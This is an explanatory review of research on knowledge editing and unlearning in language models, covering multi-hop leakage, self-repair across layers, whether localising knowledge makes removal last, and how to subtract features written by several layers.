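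After an edit, a model can fail to use the new fact without returning to the old one. Yao and colleagues changed Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom and asked for the capital of his country. The correct answer would be London under the new fact and Washington under the old one, but the model answered "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit, "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit and "not known" after fine-tuning.

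In 46% of cases, He and colleagues found the original answer still among the model's ten most likely tokens after a ROME edit. So even if an edited model gives the new answer to both direct and multi-hop questions, that is poor evidence that the old answer is gone.

Models also combine facts from pretraining more easily than facts from fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B could combine a fine-tuned fact with one from pretraining, but not two separately fine-tuned facts. An experiment that inserts a fact and then removes it may therefore miss some of the ways a model can use what it learned in pretraining.

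### Multi-hop questions after unlearning

Unlearning methods don't have to insert a new answer, so they test removal better. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-J.

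After unlearning, the researchers tried three ways to recover the facts without retraining the model. They sampled answers instead of always taking the most likely token, stored the weights at lower precision, or repeated key words from the question. The recovery rate is the share of successfully unlearned questions that the model then answered correctly.

Across all methods, models and attacks, recovery was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, often by just a few points. For example, with sampling on Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery rate after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, was 56.3% for multi-hop questions and 42.4% for direct ones. After a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words, the rate was lower for multi-hop questions, at 66.7% compared with 78.1% for direct ones.

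These results don't show that the surviving knowledge was in deeper layers. The multi-hop category includes six kinds of reasoning, and only one is a simple chain like the Picasso question. Before any recovery attempt, unlearning reduced accuracy on chain questions proportionally more than on direct ones in 8 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and less in the other 10. If these methods regularly missed a copy that chain questions use, chain questions should have lost proportionally less accuracy in many more of the combinations.

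The difference from editing may be because methods such as gradient ascent usually train the whole model, while PMET changes six early layers. Qian and colleagues didn't compare different choices of layers, so this is a guess.

Unlearning was often least effective on elimination questions, which require ruling out alternatives. Relative to the original model, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 72.0% on direct questions but by only 33.3% on elimination questions. But ruling out alternatives may make the right answer easier to guess, so some of these correct answers may not depend on the unlearned fact. Testing a model that never learned the facts would show how many questions can be answered without them.

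### Facts with many connections

A fact with many connections to other facts may be reachable in more ways, and unlearning might miss some of them. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2024, so the results may not hold for today's much larger models.

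They built a network for each subject, linking entities that appear together in the source text. They then scored each question by the entities it names. Each mention of an entity n contributes

0.85^(number of steps from n to the nearest central figure),

and the question's score is the sum. Naming a central figure adds 1, for example, and naming an entity two steps away adds about 0.72.

Before unlearning, the models recalled facts better when the question had a higher score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to continue text about the subject with generic content, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Another, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing unrelated outputs, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25 for both subjects and all four models.

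Well-connected facts therefore don't always leak more. Shah and colleagues suggest that such facts share weights with many others in the material to be forgotten, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. They didn't examine individual weights or layers to check this.

They tested whether a question's score affects recall by rewriting low-scoring questions to name more entities, such as a specific bill instead of "the legislation". The rewriting raised the share of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.69 after the generic-content method, but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. Naming the bill also gives the model a clue, so the rewriting changed more than the score. In addition, high-scoring questions began at 0.37 after gradient ascent, well above the 0.13 for low-scoring ones, although the negative correlation would suggest the reverse.

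## Do other layers make up for what is removed from one?

When an engineer changes one layer, later layers may partly cancel the change. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens on the same prompt the engineer is testing, unlike duplicate storage, where a differently worded question uses another copy of a fact.

Self-repair can let a model keep giving an answer after an engineer removes the component that produced it. It also distorts the measurements engineers use to choose where to edit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. When the head is disabled, the score falls by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. An engineer who ranks components by ablation, meaning by how much the score falls when each one is disabled, would therefore credit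 this head with less than half of what it adds.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair during factual recall in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit (the raw score) of the model's top answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how far that logit moves when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of an input they might need.

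When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

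A toy example shows why an ablation alone is hard to interpret. Suppose one component writes x, a later one adds f in response, and the output is x + f. If f is always −x, the output is zero whether or not the first component works. If f is instead zero while the first component works and equals the normal value of x when it fails, the output also stays the same. So when ablating a component doesn't change the output, the component may never have had any net influence, or a later one may have replaced it.

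McGrath and colleagues did not settle whether later layers replace the features the ablated layer would have supplied or only restore the answer's score. An engineer who wants to remove knowledge needs to know which of these happens.

### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, and found that some of the repair needs no other component to respond at all. Before unembedding, the model divides the final state by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, S′. For a head whose output affects nothing else, the score changes by

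(S/S′ − 1) × (old score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21.

Across many layers, normalisation made up for an average of around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. This figure is rough because the researchers used only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, and capped the share for each token between 0 and 100%. Normalisation can amplify any remaining evidence for an answer in the state, but it can't restore the answer if no evidence for it remains.

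Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the MLP response to small sets of neurons that cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, disabling the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The neurons involved varied a great deal between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

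### Varying the signal in steps

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it does have one. An ablation tests only one altered value, so it can't show whether a later component switched on after the loss or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along. Their October 2026 experiment therefore changes the signal gradually.

The researchers gave each model a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", or the same statement with a different city, and had it answer "True" or "False". They measured the margin by which the right answer beat the wrong one. The four models, all from 2024 and with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral trained to follow instructions. For each model, the researchers used 478 to 598 pairs of statements that it judged correctly.

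In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%. This swap adds a misleading signal as well as removing the correct one, so removing the correct signal alone should reduce the margin less.

The researchers then controlled the core with a dose, λ. If a is a core neuron's normal activation on a statement, and m is the midpoint between that value and its activation on the paired statement, they set the neuron to

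m + λ(a − m).

A dose of +1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the contrast between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of +1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 (the midpoint) and 2 on the true statement.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero applies a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past inversion, and +2 on the false statement, which makes the signal for "False" stronger than normal. Replacing activations with their average comes close to a dose of 0 over a balanced set of statements, but for some individual pairs it was equivalent to a dose of about +5 or −5.

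At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later units contributed. (A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in a layer's output.) They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the paired statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their law is

contribution = constant + slope × dose.

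A unit with a constant of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the untouched model, +1 when the contrast is removed and +4 when it is inverted. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases. It was opposing the core in the untouched model, and removing the contrast ended that opposition. A researcher who only removed the contrast would see the unit go from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

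Unlike the slope, the constant measures any contribution that remains at dose 0. At that dose, the core has the same activation on both statements, so the remaining contribution must depend on information that reached the unit by another route.

### What the doses showed

Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each unit's line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the unit's contribution at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range over which the contribution varied. A slightly curved line predicted these doses better, so the law is an approximation. The response was still gradual, whereas a backup that switches on would have stayed flat and then risen. Beyond full inversion the responses levelled off, and the law no longer applied.

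The table gives the fitted line for the counterweight with the steepest slope in each model.

| Model | Constant | Slope | Untouched (+1) | Contrast removed (0) | Inverted (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

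With the contrast removed, all four units still opposed the right verdict. They reduced the damage only by opposing it less strongly. The negative constants also mean that the units still received information about whether the statement was true. In Qwen, more of the unit's opposition came from other routes than from the core, so silencing the core evidently left much of that information in the model.

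In the three models with a two-neuron core, the two neurons were in different layers. Changing both moved the counterweights more than changing either alone, because when only one was changed, the other kept supplying part of the signal that the counterweights oppose.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the units checked for it. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because deleting an activation usually shortens the final state, while replacing it with one from another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

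The study covers one task, with a single-word answer. The researchers also chose units that make words such as "true" and "fake" more or less likely, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for models in general. The main limitation for knowledge removal is that the core carries the model's judgment of whether a statement is true, not the fact used to make that judgment. To judge the statement about the Space Needle, the model must already have compared "Seattle" with its stored knowledge. Silencing the core doesn't remove that knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an engineer removes the fact itself.

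### Opposition or dormant backup?

The best-studied case of self-repair, in GPT-2 Small (2019), has been explained both ways. The model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

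Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. They looked for backups by measuring how much more damage ablating a head did once the main heads were gone. They then removed the main heads and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The margin dropped sharply, so the change in the backups' outputs does sustain the answer.

Ahmad and colleagues applied their doses to two of the main heads in the same circuit. Seven of the ten later heads fit the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labelled backups. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head already known to suppress whichever name the model is about to predict.

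The freezing experiment fits both explanations. A head that goes from −2 to +1 and one that goes from 0 to +3 both raise their contribution by 3 after the removal, and freezing either one prevents that increase. A head that follows the law can also look dormant. With a constant of 3 and a slope of −3, it contributes nothing in the untouched model, because its support from other routes cancels its opposition to the core. Once the signal is gone, it contributes +3. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that truly switch on.

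The constant matters more for removal than whether the head was dormant. A positive constant means the unit supports the right answer using information from elsewhere. If the constant is zero, the unit contributes nothing once the signal is gone.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the repair comes from known suppressors. They disabled ten copying heads in GPT-2 XL on the same kind of sentence, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Only about a third of this (0.32) came from the known suppressors weakening, while all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. Normalisation accounts for most of the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include other components that were opposing the answer and now oppose it less.

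### What a permanent edit releases

Other components can also offset a permanent change to the weights. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Nobody had retrained the model, so the rest of the network must have offset the difference by responding to altered inputs.

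This compensation was weaker in larger models. When the researchers disabled enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model's output was still missing about 0.38 logits. These sentences only require the model to copy a name from the prompt, so they don't test knowledge stored in the weights. If the same is true of factual recall, self-repair may be a smaller obstacle to removing knowledge from today's much larger models.

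Removing a fact from one layer should likewise make later units that counteract it subtract less. Suppose again that layers 5 and 6 write 0.6 and 0.4 of the Madrid direction, and that a later unit subtracts half of the total, leaving an output of 0.5. If an edit stops layer 5 from contributing, 0.4 remains, the unit subtracts 0.2, and the output is 0.2. The output has fallen by only 0.3, although the edit removed 0.6.

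The counterweight makes this edit look half as effective as it was, but it doesn't contain the fact. The remaining output comes from layer 6. If the engineer stops that layer too, the counterweight has nothing to subtract and the output is zero. A backup with its own copy of the fact would still produce "Madrid" after both edits.

A counterweight therefore can't bring back a fact that has no other source. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights may help explain why unlearned behaviour returns so easily, but they present this as a conjecture and give no evidence for it. Counterweights could not fully explain Deeb and Roger's relearning results, in which facts left out of the retraining came back.

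An experiment could show whether the compensating units carry the removed knowledge. Researchers would edit a model's weights so that it no longer names the capitals of Spain and Portugal, then find the later units that contribute more to the right answers after the edit. They would then ask about Spain, but give each of these units the activation it has when the question is about Portugal. If a unit only offsets a signal, the swap should not shift the model's preference from "Madrid" towards "Lisbon". If the preference does shift, the unit carries information that distinguishes the two answers.

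To find where that information comes from, researchers could then erase the Madrid direction from the state that the unit's layer reads, while leaving "Spain" in place. If the layer still writes "Madrid", its own weights can supply the fact, and the engineer has to edit them too. If it stops, the unit was passing on information from another layer, and the engineer has to edit that layer instead. Erasing one direction without disturbing others is difficult, for the same reasons that it is hard to break a single handoff between layers. None of these studies ran such a test on a model after knowledge editing or unlearning.

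## Does knowing where knowledge sits make its removal last?

Engineers who edit a few chosen layers usually assume that the best layers to edit are the ones that store the fact. In January 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They combined causal tracing, which measures how well restoring a saved state recovers an answer, with ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better in the layers it identifies.

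### Predicting which layer to edit

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, the score of an edit is

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. For each fact and layer, they also measured the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer.

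They then used regression to see what predicts the score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. So once you know which layer was edited, tracing adds almost nothing to the prediction. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13).

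The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer being a bad place to edit. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer, so tracing had few other differences to predict. Reworded prompts are a fairer test because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

The version of the experiment most relevant to removal lowered the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Tracing added at most 0.3 points across four editing methods, and did no better on the 74 facts that it located in only a few layers. Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, in a version that resembles tracing itself, where the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

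### Overriding a fact without touching its store

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. For example, a strong signal for "Paris" can outweigh the signal for "Seattle".

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this inside edited models. In one example, they edited a GPT-2 model to answer "Intel" to a question about a kind of controller. Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied "controller" to the end of the prompt. After a ROME edit, the same head copied "Intel" from the subject's position. Fine-tuning the first layer instead made that layer's MLP write "Intel" so strongly that it dominated the later layers. Both edited models also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. The researchers suggest that edits may add signals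 to a circuit without changing what it stores.

If so, the regression is weak evidence about removal. An engineer can lower the probability of "Seattle" by adding an opposing signal, and that would count as a success under the erasure score. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress unwanted knowledge in this way after unlearning, and the knowledge returns when someone retrains the model. To find out whether editing the right location makes removal last, researchers have to attack the model afterwards.

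### Training the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran such attacks on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They argue that causal tracing tends to find components that turn a fact into an answer, because those affect the output most directly. Changing only these would leave the fact in the residual stream, so the researchers looked for the MLPs that put it there.

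Their main data set covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport, and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply: 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Such a probe needs a small set of possible answers, so for more varied facts they used path patching, which changes the signal along a single connection. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

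Next they fine-tuned only the chosen components, with extra loss terms to preserve the model's knowledge of other facts and its performance on general text. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random. They kept the number of trainable weights the same in each case. They also tried training all the MLPs and training the whole model. The table shows accuracy after they tried to make the models forget every basketball player.

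| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching completely removed the knowledge when questions were in the original format, but left most of it available in multiple choice. Training the lookup layers lowered the scores in both formats. But the right answer to every question was "basketball", so a model could also appear to have forgotten the facts by learning never to choose it. That may be why two of the scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports.

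A second task avoids this problem. The researchers picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and taught the model a wrong sport for each. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%.

They then applied Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining each model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. Up to 63% of the held-out answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below the one in three expected from guessing. That suggests the false answers remained after retraining, which is a good result for an edit but doesn't establish that the true answers had been removed from the model.

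The advantage over training without any localisation was also much smaller. Guo and colleagues report that training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was "competitive" in the relearning test. On the more varied facts, no model regained more than 7%, too little to tell the methods apart.

Probes gave similar results. A probe on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers. This difference is partly due to the design, because training late layers can't change the states of earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or a random set of MLPs did about as well as editing the lookup layers.

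The lookup layers are close to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing. In Gemma-7B, however, causal tracing in this study pointed to later MLPs. The results therefore support training early MLPs more than they support rejecting every use of causal tracing.

### Unlearning with the right weights known in advance

A localisation method can fail because it picks the wrong weights, or because picking the right ones doesn't help. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by choosing in advance where to put the knowledge.

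They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with TOFU's questions about invented authors. They first trained each model on the 90% of questions it should keep. Then they selected a random 10% of the value vectors in its MLPs (the vectors that individual neurons add to the stream) and trained only those vectors on the remaining questions. Finally, they made the model unlearn those questions by changing either the same vectors, which they call the oracle condition, or a different random 10%.

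The researchers scored the result by extraction strength, the share of an answer the model can complete when given the part before it. If it needs the first quarter, the extraction strength is 0.75. An ideal model has a strength of 0 on the unwanted answers and 1 on the others. Unlearning usually lowers both, so the researchers blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5% and plotted the trade-off as a curve. The table gives the area under that curve, averaged over five runs, where higher is better.

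| Unlearning method | Llama, oracle | Llama, random | OLMo, oracle | OLMo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Unwanted answers as negative examples (NPO) | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Preference for "I don't know" (DPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Scrambled activations (RMU) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right vectors made no detectable difference. No p-value was below 0.3, either on the first score or on a second based on TOFU's comparison with a model that never saw the data. On the second score, all the unlearned models were still easy to distinguish from such a model, so both conditions removed the knowledge poorly. In a separate test, three published localisation methods did slightly worse than a random choice.

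The researchers wondered whether the training objective was too indirect for knowing the location to help. They then tried a more direct one, which pushes each layer's MLP output towards that of the model that had never learned the answers. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two neurons are active on a question about Madrid, with activations of 1 and 0.5, and the first neuron's value vector writes 0.6 of the Madrid direction. An engineer can set that vector to zero. But the engineer can also leave it alone and make the second neuron's vector write −1.2 of the same direction. The layer's output is then

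1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0,

which is what the first edit would give. If a differently worded question activates only the first neuron, "Madrid" comes back.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies ran different tests, which may be why they seem to give opposite answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention right after unlearning, and their main experiments did not test relearning. Their measurement would give both edits in the example the same score, although only one removes what the first neuron stores.

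The two studies also define location differently. Guo and colleagues compared early layers with late ones. In the TOFU experiment, the right and wrong vectors were both scattered at random across the network, so neither choice favoured early or late layers. A wrong vector was often in the same layer as a right one and so well placed to cancel it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the choice of layer is unimportant.

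Guo and colleagues also trained the model on facts it should keep while they edited it, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues deliberately did not. The TOFU answers came from fine-tuning that changed only a fixed tenth of the vectors, while the athletes' sports came from pretraining, which can change every weight.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by planting knowledge in known weights, rather than searching for where it sits, and then trying to recover it after unlearning. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 fictional people, split into six groups. Text about each group could change only its own random 5% of the weights, which excluded the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the last two layers. Ordinary text could change all the weights. This is a form of gradient routing applied to individual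 weights. The profiles to forget share no assigned weights with the profiles to keep.

Existing unlearning methods did well on tests of the models' answers alone, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it removed the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better than existing methods.

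This is the best evidence so far that location affects how long removal lasts, and it fits the Madrid example. However, the conditions were favourable. The training data included 1.4 billion tokens of text about the fictional people and another 2 billion of questions and answers, alongside 4.3 billion of ordinary text, so the models saw these details far more often than an ordinary model sees a typical private address. The groups were also separate, so removing one person's details need not damage another's, whereas in an ordinary model the same weights may serve both.

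The developer of an ordinary model doesn't have a map of where knowledge sits in the weights either. A localisation method can produce one, but comparing it with a map from a second method would only show whether the two agree. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from knowledge that models learned in ordinary training. It identifies vectors in two open language models that each seem to encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

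### Networks whose knowledge is readable

In very small networks, researchers can read the knowledge directly from the weights without searching for it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 inputs in four groups, and the network should answer "yes" if all the inputs in at least one group are on. Each group, called a clause, stands for one piece of knowledge. Some first-layer neurons detect a clause by having large positive weights on its inputs. Others suppress false alarms.

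The researchers made each network forget one clause while still recognising the rest, then retrained it. They tried three methods of unlearning: gradient ascent, subtracting a "task vector" (the weight change that further training on the clause produces), and distilling a new network without examples of the clause. The distance in the table compares the directions of the clause's weights before and after unlearning, where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. The other columns give the median number of passes through the data before the network again recognised the clause 80% of the time.

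| Method | Distance | Retrained on all the original data | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | Not within 60 | Not within 60 |

After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognised the clause, but the pattern that encodes it was almost unchanged. Training on other clauses often restored recognition. The distilled networks had new weights and resisted both kinds of retraining. They relearned the clause in 17 passes when trained on it alone, but every example in that training had the answer "yes", so a network could appear to have relearned the clause just by answering "yes" more often.

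Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge returned through random drift or by reversing the unlearning. For the weights connecting one neuron to one clause, they calculated what share of the movement during retraining was along the line between the weights' values after unlearning and their original values. The average share was between 0.91 and 1.00. For a clause with four inputs, movement in a random direction would give about 0.42. The weights for clauses that the network had never forgotten also moved along this line, so the unlearning had evidently changed much more than the knowledge it targeted.

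These networks have no attention or residual stream, and nobody has checked how well their behaviour predicts that of large models. Their results still agree with those from language models, where Deeb and Roger also recovered facts by retraining on unrelated ones, and distillation into fresh weights also made unlearning more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that relearning easily reverses changes to the dominant components of a language model's representations, and that changes to the minor components last longer. An unlearning method that targets the minor components left less knowledge to recover on WMDP and on questions about the years of events. An engineer may therefore have to choose the right components within a layer as well as the right layer.

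### Zero accuracy and full restoration

An image classifier can appear to have completely forgotten a class that its layers still support recognizing. Jang and colleagues ran their restoration test, which inserts amplified SAE features from the original model, on a vision transformer trained to sort images into ten classes. Their features were specific to the forgotten class. Removing the bird features from the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than a quarter of a point.

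After training on random labels for birds, the model recognised no birds, but restoring the bird features at layer 8, 9 or 10 brought its accuracy to 100%. SalUn, an unlearning method that concentrates on the weights estimated to be most relevant, also reduced accuracy to zero, and restoring the features brought it back to between 63% and 96%, depending on the layer. Only one method, which resets whole layers, kept accuracy at zero throughout.

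The control experiment makes these figures hard to interpret. The researchers also fine-tuned the pretrained model without any birds, and restoration raised its accuracy on birds from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They conclude, plausibly, that pretraining had already taught the model features for birds. If so, a high score after restoration doesn't show that an unlearning method failed to remove what fine-tuning had taught. The zero for the method that resets layers is also ambiguous, because the new layers may be unable to use the old feature directions even if earlier layers still produce them.

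The warning about outputs applies most safely to language models, and LACUNA supports it with a direct test. The restoration percentages don't apply, because a classifier has one label for each class, while a language model can use a fact in many different answers. Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### What localisation has improved so far

The benefit depends on the test and on the alternative.

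| Test | Comparison | Benefit of localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the answer (Hase and colleagues) | Layers with large and small tracing effects | Almost none |
| Balance of forgetting and retention (Lee, Hwang and colleagues) | Known weights and random ones | None detected |
| Multiple-choice questions (Guo and colleagues) | Lookup layers and the whole model | Clear for inserting a new answer, smaller for removing the old one |
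| Relearning (Guo and colleagues) | Lookup layers and components found by tracing | Large, but training the whole model came close |
| Recovery attacks (Boglioni and colleagues) | Known weights and existing methods | Clear |

The strongest result comes from models in which the researchers had chosen where the knowledge was stored. For knowledge from ordinary pretraining, the lookup layers are the most promising target, but changing them resists relearning only slightly better than training the whole model. A relearning test on the TOFU models would help to explain the gap between these results. If answers returned more easily after changes to the wrong vectors than to the right ones, location would affect durability even though the scores right after unlearning were equal.

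## Does acting on many layers remove more than acting on one?

Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held the details they wanted to remove, and those weights lay in nearly every layer. The number of layers a method reaches doesn't determine whether its effect lasts, though an engineer who doesn't know which weights to change might try to compensate by acting on many layers at once. A change to one weight matrix stays in the model even though it is made in only one layer. Software that runs alongside a model can alter the state at every layer, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the software.

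### Subtracting a feature that several layers write

An SAE feature belongs to one layer, so it is clear where to subtract it. A feature from a crosscoder or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers, and subtracting it from all of them can remove too much.

Suppose layer 5 writes 1.0 of the Madrid direction, and layers 6 and 7 each add half of what is already there. Layer 6 then writes 0.5 and layer 7 writes 0.75, for a total of 2.25. A CLT could represent this as one feature that reads at layer 5 and writes 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75 to layers 5, 6 and 7.

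An engineer might subtract those amounts one after another as the model runs. Subtracting 1.0 after layer 5 leaves 0. Layer 6 then has nothing to amplify, so it adds nothing, but the engineer still subtracts 0.5, which leaves −0.5. Layer 7 adds half of that (−0.25), and subtracting 0.75 brings the total to −1.5. Without the subtractions the total would have been 2.25, so the engineer has lowered it by 3.75.

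*Circuit Tracing* warns about this double counting, which can compound over many layers. It doesn't happen if each layer writes its share independently. The table shows how much of the Madrid direction is left after layer 7 in each case.

| Intervention | Layers 6 and 7 amplify | Each layer writes independently |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract at layer 5 only | 0 | 1.25 |
| Subtract at all three layers as the model runs | −1.5 | 0 |
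| Constrained patching of layers 5 to 7 | 0 | 0 |

The Anthropic researchers avoid this problem with constrained patching, shown in the last row. They run the model normally, save the output of each MLP, and subtract the feature's contribution from the saved outputs. They then hold the MLPs in the chosen range at these reduced values and let the layers above the range run as usual. In the example, the three outputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75 all become 0.

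Constrained patching can overstate what a permanent edit would remove. If layer 7 had its own copy of the fact and wrote "Madrid" whenever the signal was missing, constrained patching would stop it from doing so, but a permanent edit to layer 5 would not.

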